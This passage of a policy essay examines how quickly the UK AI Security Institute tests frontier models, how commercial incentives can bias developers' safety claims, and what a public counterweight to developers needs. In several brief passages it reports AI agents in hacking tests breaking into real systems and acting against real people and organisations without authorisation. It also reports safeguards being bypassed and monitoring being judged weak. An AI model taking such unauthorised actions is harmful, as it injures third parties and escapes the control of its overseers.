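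Some of AISI's staff call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't plan to stay long. Exceptions to open competition are also meant to bring in specialists for a fixed period. AISI therefore has to keep replacing people, and its speed depends on the commission continuing to let it use these exceptions.

### How fast AISI works

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its findings on the model's hacking abilities six days later. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing.

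The six days don't cover all of AISI's work, because it had Mythos Preview before the announcement and ran its sabotage tests on pre-release versions. Neither AISI nor Anthropic has said when access began. In January 2026 a minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to tell Parliament which companies' models AISI had tested before release, saying that the government doesn't give a running commentary on such things (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That policy may be why the date hasn't been published.

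The timing can be narrowed down, though. Anthropic gave its own staff the first early version on 24 February, and outsiders are unlikely to have had it sooner. The company also used results from outside testers, including government organisations, in the risk assessment it published with the model.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before AISI's report |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get the first early version | 48 |
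| Between these dates, most likely | AISI gets access | 6 to 48 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 6 |
| 13 April | AISI publishes its findings on hacking | 0 |

So AISI probably took between one and seven weeks to produce its findings. AISI thought hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and even seven weeks is only about a third of that. For this model at least, a public body finished its work while the findings were still useful.

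AISI could do so because it had spent years building harder and harder hacking tests, and by April it had a range ready that several earlier models had already attempted. If it had started designing the range when Anthropic offered access, the report would have come out much later. Somebody had funded the earlier work without knowing which model it would be used to test.

It also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so however quickly it works, it can't publish timely findings about one that a developer withholds. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that in September 2026 Anthropic left AISI out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, although AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*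 (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might withhold further models.

AISI isn't quick at everything. Its grant fund may have taken more than five months to make awards. In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. Almost two months later the committee's chair wrote to complain that AISI had only just replied, and had offered a date when members would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI took about as long to reply as it did, at most, to test Mythos Preview. Ministers were moving AISI between departments that summer and it was changing directors, which may explain the delay.

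Working fast with dangerous models has its own risks. In July 2026, during a routine hacking test at the AI Security Institute (AISI), some of the AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. Its security team noticed the problem on 28 July, when unusual data transfers began leaving its research systems. Whether or not haste played any part, a laboratory that runs tests like these needs some checks that will slow it down.

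### The Incubator for AI

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds AI tools for the public sector, is a useful comparison because it had much in common with AISI. The government set it up in November 2023, the month Sunak announced AISI, and both have spent much of the time since in the same science department. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, called the incubator a "hit squad" and promised it 70 staff.

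The incubator struggled to hire staff. In the financial year that ended in March 2025, it spent £5 million of its £12 million budget. The department told the Financial Times, which had requested the figures under freedom of information law, that the shortfall was "primarily driven by delays in recruitment". Fudzilla, which relayed the newspaper's report, added that the incubator had 46 staff at the beginning of June 2025. A shortage of applicants doesn't seem to have been the cause, since nearly 250 people reportedly applied for a recent batch of posts.

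The department also said it didn't recognise the claims about hiring problems, and that recruitment can take time when you want the best people. This is hard to reconcile with its own explanation of the underspend. The incubator kept growing, and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence's *About us* later listed about 60 staff, still short of Dowden's 70. Most of them came from outside the civil service.

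Pay may account for some of the difference. The incubator's average salary was £67,300 in 2024–25, almost twice the civil service median but less than half of AISI's ceiling. The real gap with AISI is smaller, because this compares an average with a ceiling. It isn't clear whether the incubator could use class approvals. If it couldn't, the comparison suggests they matter a great deal. If it could, something else held it back, and other bodies shouldn't expect class approvals alone to fix their hiring.

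### Whether AISI will slow down as it ages

Herbie Bradley, a former member of AISI's technical staff, has described how it managed to move fast in its early days. His advice, in an interview that The Entrepreneurs Network's *Arc of History* quotes at length, is to start a new team, because an existing one is probably too tangled up in bureaucracy already. The team needs strong political backing, so that it can hire people in ways its department has never tried. It also needs a reason to hurry, such as a summit at short notice, and it should recruit from outside government. (The British government had used a similar recipe for its Vaccine Taskforce in 2020.)

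The incubator had a new team, a deputy prime minister behind it and plenty of outsiders, but it still recruited slowly. Bradley's conditions may be necessary, but they don't seem to be enough. Mulgrew has also found that a team with strong support from ministers can't simply do whatever it wants, though people in the technology industry often imagine it can.

Bradley also thinks that a fast team gradually slows down, as the government's systems for personnel, contracts and finance make it more like the rest of government, and that ministers may then have to start another one. If he is right, AISI is an exception that exists because particular ministers wanted it, and its early record is a poor guide to how it will perform in ten years. This is a serious objection, because a testing body that slowed down after three years would be failing just as the models became more dangerous.

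Irving, who stayed until 2026, saw the opposite happen. He thinks the friction at AISI has in many ways fallen over time, because a team that gets results with its freedom tends to win more of it. The commission's decision to let AISI fill more posts after a successful pilot fits his account. Irving isn't a neutral witness, since he plans to keep advising AISI and was encouraging readers to apply for his job. But he worked there longer than Bradley, who was there early on, and he described what had happened at AISI, while Bradley described what usually happens to teams like it. Both could be right if AISI is still young enough for its successes to outweigh the pressure to conform.

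AISI's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 shows how much it depends on ministers. Dunlop writes in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that reorganisations of this kind can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including new computer systems, aligning salaries and lost productivity. Aligning salaries could be awkward for AISI, which has to pay its specialists unusually well.

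AISI's leaders have changed often too. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted to a senior post in the science department, and Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him on an interim basis (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). Henry de Zoete, the adviser whom Bradley credits with much of AISI's early political support, took over in August 2026 (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). His appointment is a good sign for AISI's speed in the next few years, since he knows how it got its freedoms. It also suggests that those freedoms depend on a small group of people.

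AISI has so far kept its funding under three prime ministers from two parties. Many government initiatives lose theirs sooner. But none of those governments has yet had to choose between AISI and a higher priority.

The best reply to the objection is that the Civil Service Commission has extended class approvals, the hiring method AISI uses, to other organisations. A procedure that a regulator runs for several bodies should be harder to lose than a favour from one minister, and it could survive even if AISI declined. However, the commission hasn't named those organisations or published their results. The method also covers only hiring, so a body could recruit engineers quickly and still wait months for permission to buy them computers.

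### What one success can prove

Accountability rules don't always make a public body too slow to test AI models. AISI hired specialists without a full open competition, under the regulator's oversight, and reported on a dangerous new model in at most seven weeks.

AISI's success doesn't refute the weaker claim that public bodies will usually be too slow unless somebody powerful keeps removing obstacles for them, because one case doesn't show how often such attempts work. People also pay more attention to AISI because it did well. The incubator, a similar team with a similar start and the same parent department, spent less than half its budget because it couldn't hire quickly enough. Two cases are too few to show whether fast or slow bodies are typical.

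Better evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. If the commission published how long each organisation took to fill its technical posts before and after it got a class approval, readers could tell much more easily whether the method works in general or AISI was a special case.

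## How commercial incentives can bend safety judgements

A fast government tester is worth its cost only if it can tell the public something that developers wouldn't. Even Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the pursuit of profit can set off a "race to the bottom" among developers, which makes AI more dangerous.

People who make this complaint often run four different problems together.

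| Problem | What the company does | Could it happen without rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Underinvestment | Skips a precaution because other people would bear most of the harm | Yes |
| Racing | Skimps on safety because a rival might finish first | No |
| Topic choice | Studies the safety problems that matter to its products | Yes |
| Biased judgement | Reads or reports its own results too favourably | Yes |

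Biased judgement differs from the other effects of commercial incentives on safety because it involves getting the risk wrong. A company could skip precautions, race its rivals and study only what helps it sell, and still publish an accurate account of how dangerous its model is. A public grant can pay for neglected precautions or research topics, but it can't make a company's account of itself more honest.

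### Underinvestment

Suppose a safety measure costs a company £10 million and prevents expected harm of £30 million. The company would have borne only a fifth of that harm, and most of it would have fallen on strangers.

company's result = (30 ÷ 5) − 10 = 6 − 10 = −4

everyone's result = 30 − 10 = +20

The company would gain 6 from the measure but pay 10 for it, so it declines, although the measure's total benefit is three times its cost. This can happen even when everyone involved is careful and honest and the company has estimated the harm perfectly.

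Suppose a precaution would cost a company 10 and prevent harm worth 30, of which the company would bear only 6. The company would lose money by taking the precaution, so it has a commercial reason not to. That would change if it had to bear more than a third of the harm (10 ÷ 30), so lawsuits and angry customers can help by raising its share. A government could also pay part of the cost. A grant of slightly more than 4 would be enough here, as long as officials could tell that the company wouldn't have taken the precaution anyway.

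*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out a more realistic version. One developer sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers rather than the developer. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each agency over the price of access. The agencies then decide on their own safety spending and compete for travellers.

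An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Since part of each agency's gain is another agency's loss, together they generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

The developer has a weaker incentive. Its safety work benefits every agency at once, but it earns money from that work only through higher fees, and it has to bargain for those. While the agencies are still adding safety training of their own, and if they pay by subscription, Tsoy's formulas imply roughly this:

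developer's safety data ÷ best amount for the industry = φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

Here φ is the developer's bargaining power and ρ is how well its general safety data carry over to the agencies' particular tasks, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If both are 0.5, the developer collects about a quarter (0.5² = 0.25) of the amount of safety data that would be best for the industry as a whole. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they can't do so because they bargain separately.

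Competition doesn't always help, even among the agencies, because it can reduce their profits so much that they have less reason to invest, and total safety spending falls. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum standard raises spending, though one that is too strict could drive the developer out of the market. Subsidies would also raise spending, at the taxpayer's expense.

Tsoy limits the analysis to ordinary errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and assumes a single developer and identical agencies. Leaving out catastrophic risks probably makes the developer's incentives look better than they are. A travel agency notices when its chatbot misleads a customer and can demand a better chatbot, but most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have bought anything from the developer.

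### Racing

A company racing its competitors may skimp on safety even if it would suffer all the harm itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the leading developers to players in a prisoner's dilemma. They might all be better off if they all slowed down, but any developer that slows down alone falls behind.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the standard model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of skill, which is partly luck, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended,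 the result is a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

The teams also differ from a single careful planner in minding who wins. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity. At 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to succeed safely, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, they all settle on the same level of safety, up to a maximum of 1:

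safety = range of skill ÷ (number of teams × enmity)

In the model, two teams with a skill range of 1 and full enmity each choose a safety level of one half, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With four teams the chance rises to 75%, but halving the enmity between them brings it back to 50%. A wider range of skill also lowers the risk, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins.

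The race becomes more dangerous when the teams know every team's skill. The leader then sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity, because any more caution would let the runner-up overtake by dropping its own precautions. Among four teams with a skill range of 1, the average lead is one fifth. With full enmity, the chance of disaster is therefore 80% on average, compared with 75% when no team knows any team's skill, even its own. Published benchmark scores may have a similar effect on developers, since they show each company how close its rivals are.

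The model has one race, one prize and no customers, and safety is only a disadvantage in it. Real developers release AI models every few months and can lose business over an unsafe one, so the theoretical model's percentages don't measure the actual chance of disaster. Its more useful result is that a company's precautions may depend on how far ahead it is, so a market leader's good behaviour may not be typical.

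Developers could in principle escape the dilemma by agreeing to slow down together, but competition law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an investigation may deter companies from cooperating on safety, even if their fears have little legal basis. Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on this in 2024. The companies have an interest in the argument, since permission to coordinate would also benefit them in ways unrelated to safety.

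### What safety costs in computing power

Safety research needs the same chips that serve paying customers and train better models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has described its computing power to investors as "a single, fungible pool" and said that demand has historically exceeded what it can supply. When a company could sell all its computing power, each chip it gives to safety means lost sales or slower progress.

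Gan models a period in which AI goes from automating the work of programmers to outperforming top experts in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the developer devotes 50% of its computing power to more capable models, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. Gan then has a regulator move some of that computing power into safety research, within limits on how much service customers lose and how long any new capability is delayed.

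If customers give up 11.5% of their services over the period to provide the extra computing power, and safety research gets more of it early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. A starting risk of 25% falls to 14%. Early research is more valuable because what researchers learn protects against all later dangers.

Taking the computing power from capability research instead would slow progress, but less than proportionally. Gan assumes in the baseline that the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, so halving the computing power cuts the pace by about 29%. Which source does less harm depends mainly on the share of computing power that will serve customers once the period is over. If that share is above about 63.5%, delay harms customers a lot, and the regulator should take the chips from customers now. Below that, it should take some from capability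 research as well. In one developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of spending on computing power was for uses other than serving paying customers. Gan calculates that for such a company, taking computing power from capability research would do less harm, even if customers could later use everything it freed up.

The probabilities of 75% and 25% are assumptions, so the results show how much safety research might help if the risk were that large, but they are not evidence that it is. Gan's regulator also controls a single developer, with rivals represented only by a 12-month limit on delay. Without the regulator, a company would have to weigh a large and certain loss of sales against a reduction in risk that mostly benefits other people, which is the underinvestment problem again.

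### Which topics companies study

Companies also decide which safety problems to work on. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six leading American universities. It draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which a language model identified 1,178 as being about safety and reliability.

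The companies concentrated on alignment and testing models before release, while research on bias came mostly from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and addictive or persuasive behaviour. They found that 4% of company papers on generative AI mentioned at least one of these subjects, compared with 6% of university papers.

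That difference is small, and it is hard to blame commerce for a neglect that universities mostly share. The breakdown by subject is more revealing. The counts below are adjusted for how many of a paper's authors worked at each institution, and the percentages are shares of all the generative AI papers from each group.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
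| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Flattery, persuasion and similar behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |

Universities devoted nearly three times as large a share of their papers to misinformation as companies did, while companies devoted about twice as large a share to accuracy as universities did. This is roughly what one would expect if companies study the failures that annoy their customers. A business that buys a coding assistant cares much more about coding errors than about whether somebody else uses the same model to write propaganda.

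Still, these are small numbers from a keyword search, and they cover only published work, so they would miss any research on misinformation that a company might keep private. Companies also devoted a larger share of their research to safety and reliability overall, 16% compared with 12%, so they weren't neglecting the field. Strauss and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to belief rather than money, because many people at these companies worry more about future catastrophes than about present-day harms. A reader who shares that worry might think the companies chose the right topics.

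### Sponsored research in medicine

Biased judgement is much harder to measure, because it requires knowing what an unbiased researcher would have concluded. The best evidence comes from medicine, because companies and independent funders often pay for trials of similar products.

Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined many such comparisons in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. Manufacturer-sponsored trials of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely as independent trials to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 independent trials found that a product worked and 50 reached a favourable conclusion, the figures for 100 sponsored trials would be about 64 and 67.

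The sponsored trials were at least as careful by the usual standards and, if anything, better at blinding, which means hiding from patients and doctors who is getting which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. A sponsor can run a trial carefully and still favour its drug by comparing it with a weak alternative or describing a mixed result generously. Companies may also pay for trials mainly when they already expect the product to work, which would be an innocent explanation for some of the gap.

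The medical evidence is a good reason to look for sponsorship bias in AI, but we can't use it to estimate how large that bias is. The figures above are about whether products work, whereas a safety judgement is about harm. The sponsored trials were 1.37 times as likely to have favourable results on harm, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the true effect could lie in either direction. Drug trials also have agreed methods, control groups and regulators who can demand the data. AI developers have more freedom to choose their tests and describe the results, which leaves more room for bias but also makes bias harder to prove.

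### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A developer's report on the dangers of its own models is the closest thing AI has to a sponsored trial. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment. The argument rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Such claims involve a lot of judgement. Several of the supporting claims are only that something is "somewhat unlikely", and Anthropic decides how much evidence is needed to support them.

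METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, gave an outside opinion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If the risk is low only because the models are limited, Anthropic will need a different argument once the models improve.

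Some people who read Anthropic's internal version of a report saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for leaving them out, but the public version would still have given readers too favourable an impression.

METR has disagreed with Anthropic in the same direction before and since. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported the claim, in its February 2026 edition, that there was very little catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August edition, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible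 that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

METR was less reassured than Anthropic in all three reviews. This is consistent with biased judgement, but outsiders could also be less confident because they know less. The October review is some evidence against this second explanation, because METR's view of the monitoring worsened after it saw the withheld examples. None of the reviews shows that Anthropic reported anything it believed to be false.

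METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell caution from self-interest. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Keeping such information from rivals protects Anthropic's lead, and it may also slow a dangerous race. Outsiders who can't see the evidence can't tell which reason mattered more.

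### METR's own ties

METR isn't fully independent either. Anthropic could veto publication of the October review or redact any part of the text. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed only wording and minor points, not their conclusions. In September, METR (2026) had assessed Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement that let the company review and edit the summary. For the November assessments, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers about any redactions.

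*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside if it followed the rules for financial auditors, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has.

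These are fair objections to relying on METR alone. Friendship with Anthropic's staff, or fear of losing access, would tend to make a reviewer more lenient. A reader might therefore discount METR's agreement that the risk is low, but the same ties make its criticism of the report more believable. Who should pay and appoint such reviewers is a separate question.

### Why companies may still be careful

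A developer has plenty of reasons to take safety seriously, because an unsafe model can be expensive for the company that made it. Axios reported Sam Altman as saying that a security breach in the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Developers also face lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues counted nearly 30 over copyright alone by 2025, as well as cases against Character.ai over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. In the worked example, each of these pressures raises the share of the harm that the company bears, and that share only needs to pass a third.

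Liability works best for harms that a court can trace to a company and that the company can afford to pay for. No company could pay for the deaths of millions of people, so it would bear only a small share of the losses from a catastrophe, however strict the law is. Pressure from customers is also limited, because they mostly reward protection from harms they would suffer themselves.

Staff may be a stronger influence, because a developer can't easily replace its best researchers. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", while accepting that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". His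 evidence is his own experience, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. But the mechanism is plausible, and many staff clearly care. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026 that asked for help in slowing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed it.

Developers also have information that nobody else has. After Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests, it searched about 481 million of its own records for similar cases (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). An automated scan picked out 9.2 million records, which Claude, the company's own model, then reviewed. The search found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. No outside body could have run this search without the company's help.

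The company's first search had been much smaller, though, at around 141,000 records, and it had missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic had the information all along but found that incident only when an outside request led it to gather records to share with METR.

Companies sometimes publish things that make them look bad. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming facts that it could have kept quiet. In its August report, for instance, Anthropic admitted that it had accidentally trained a model on misaligned behaviour and that unmonitored agents had had access to sensitive resources, both of which a company that cared only about its image would have left out.

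Others have been less forthcoming. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) complain that OpenAI's first announcements greatly understated how serious its agents' break-ins were, and that the public learned the full story only in August. They are campaigning against the development of advanced AI and are unlikely to judge OpenAI generously. But METR investigated the incident that month, so readers didn't have to rely on OpenAI's account or theirs.

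### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. The company wanted time to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to alignment and related projects, according to Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

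Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining suggests that commercial incentives don't settle everything. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is a lot when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It would be nearly half of a three-month lead. Amodei also said that no incident had prompted the decision. If so, Anthropic gave up something valuable without being forced to, and it gave up more by moving the staff.

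The delay may barely slow the pace of AI. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. That is only about 5 to 7% of the six weeks, presumably because smaller-scale research and other developers' work continue in the meantime. Earlier in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as in the previous year.

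Anthropic mainly wanted the time to improve security and alignment, so the delay could still be worthwhile despite its small effect on dates. If the extra staff fix a serious weakness before January, it won't matter that the postponement was only three days. But Anthropic sets the standard that its next model has to meet, and it will also decide whether the model has met it. Outsiders can confirm that training started late much more easily than they can confirm that the extra time made the model safer.

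The delay also has possible commercial explanations. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for caution might reassure investors and customers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that the company calling for restraint was also winning the race. The race model offers a less cynical version of this point, that a leader can take precautions that a company in second place can't. The delay is good evidence that a developer in Anthropic's position will sometimes make commercial sacrifices for safety. A similar delay by a company that was behind would be much stronger evidence.

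Some critics had doubted that Anthropic would slow down at all. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The delay is at least modest evidence against that prediction. It does less to address the concerns of Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee. He had told Fortune in September that earlier voluntary slowdowns were a good first step but too ad hoc, and he wanted predictable pacing that outsiders could verify. Anthropic could end this delay, or decline to repeat it, at any time.

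### Resignations over safety

Some employees have concluded that pressure from inside isn't enough. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Digital Market Reports wrote in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) that David Robinson had left OpenAI by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

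Robinson's departure is the more relevant, since he had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and must have seen how the company reached its published judgements. But a broken culture is a general complaint that doesn't show any particular report was misleading. Two resignations are also weak evidence of what the thousands who stayed think. In the same month, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He was still working there, and he judged the current models to be low-risk. So staff at Anthropic can express alarming views in public and keep their jobs, which is some evidence against the idea that the company suppresses bad news.

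Resignations may also weaken the pressure that Amodei relies on. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published in October 2026, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to resign. If many of them did, developers would lose the people most likely to object to a convenient safety judgement, and recruits who cared about safety would have less bargaining power. But researchers who leave can speak more freely, and might take their knowledge to a public body such as AISI if they were willing to accept a pay cut.

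## What a counterweight to developers needs

A counterweight is a body that can change what developers do when their commercial interests conflict with public safety. It has to get a company to take a precaution, delay a release or admit a weakness when the company otherwise wouldn't have. Good papers and clever staff aren't enough, because a researcher who leaves a developer for a public body may do excellent work there without changing anything the developer does.

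Public money can be useful in other ways. A government substitutes for companies when it pays for research they won't do, and much of the theoretical work that AISI funds is probably of this kind. It subsidises companies when it pays for research they would otherwise have paid for themselves. A regulator can compel companies to act, but it is a counterweight only if people expect it to use its powers. A body without powers can also be a counterweight if companies have some other reason to listen to it.

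It is often hard to tell whether a public body is acting as a counterweight to a developer or just saving it money, because outsiders rarely know what the developer would have done otherwise. Suppose AISI breaks through a chatbot's safeguards and the developer repairs them. AISI has saved the developer some money if it was about to hire a security firm to do the same job, but has acted as a counterweight if the developer would rather not have looked and has to postpone a release to fix the problem.

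### Five requirements

In the earlier example of underinvestment, a precaution cost a company 10 and spared it only 6 of the harm, so the company was 4 better off without it. A public body makes the precaution worthwhile if

chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught > 10 − 6 = 4

The cost might be a fine, a delayed release or lost sales after a bad report. It has to be more than 8 if the body catches half of all such lapses, and more than 40 if it catches a tenth. Because the deterrent depends on the chance of being caught multiplied by the cost, even excellent testers achieve little if everyone ignores them, as do very large fines if officials don't know what the companies are doing.

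A body needs money, expertise and access to models to catch developers' lapses. It also needs a way to ensure that lapses have consequences, such as legal powers, the ability to publish its findings or influence with a minister. Finally, it needs continuity, since a company has little reason to worry about a watchdog that may be gone before the company's next model comes out.

The early American institute lacked money and continuity. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, worked at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025. In his talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025), he said that Congress had never authorised or funded it, and that it ran on "couch change" left over in the Commerce Department's budget. Stanford had lent him to the government for free, which he called one of his main qualifications for the job.

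Four kinds of public or publicly funded body have very different gaps.

| Body | Money | Expertise | Access to models | Way to make findings count | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million a year | Strong | Before release, if developers agree | Persuasion, publication, links to other agencies | Good so far |
| American centre | About $15 million this year | Strong but small | Before release, if developers agree | Very little | Weak |
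| EU AI Office | €46.5 million as of 2025 | Growing | A legal right since August 2026 | Fines and withdrawal from the market, both unused | A permanent law, but many temporary posts |
| University team | One grant | Often strong | Mostly released models | Publication | Ends with the grant |

### AISI's influence without powers

AISI relies on developers' permission to test their models. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The New York Times, but it has no regulatory power and developers don't tell it how they train their models. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks safeguards, said the companies "actually strengthen their system with us".

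Some of these findings reach the public through system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models. Transformer reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on defending themselves. AISI can therefore help warn the people a model might harm, even when the developer ignores it.

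So AISI does affect products, but most of its known effects are in areas where safety also serves developers' commercial interests. Developers don't want the bad publicity of a chatbot explaining how to make anthrax, and AISI finds the weakness for free. A delayed release or an abandoned feature would be much better evidence that AISI acts as a counterweight. Neither The New York Times nor Transformer describes one, but AISI keeps a lot of its research private, so one could have happened without outsiders knowing.

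Voluntary access is also least reliable when it matters most, because a developer that expects an unwelcome result can leave AISI out. Anthropic left it out with Mythos 5.1, whatever its reasons. AISI presumably knows this and may hesitate to make expensive demands of a company whose next model it hopes to see.

Knowing nothing about how a model was trained limits what AISI can find. For example, once Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained a model on misaligned behaviour, it knew which behaviour to look for. A tester with only the finished model would have had to find that behaviour by chance.

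### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

The American government has shown that it can stop a frontier model within days. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. By 13 June the Commerce Department had blocked foreign access to both, after officials reportedly found ways around their safeguards. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that the order in effect forced Anthropic to shut the models down. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of the security concerns.

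No other government action in this field has cost a developer so much so quickly. The department had the will and the legal authority to act, and it did so within four days of the release, so the general complaint that government is slow seems too simple.

The American centre is part of the same department, and it seems to have tested the model days before the model went offline. Its head, Chris Fall, later held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials. But Transformer concluded that the centre's tests had little influence and that the decision resulted from a struggle among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Wiles and Bessent then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The centre had just as little influence when the administration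 delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

The centre's own testers may have found the ways around the safeguards, in which case the centre mattered more than Transformer thought. But nobody in the government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to it.

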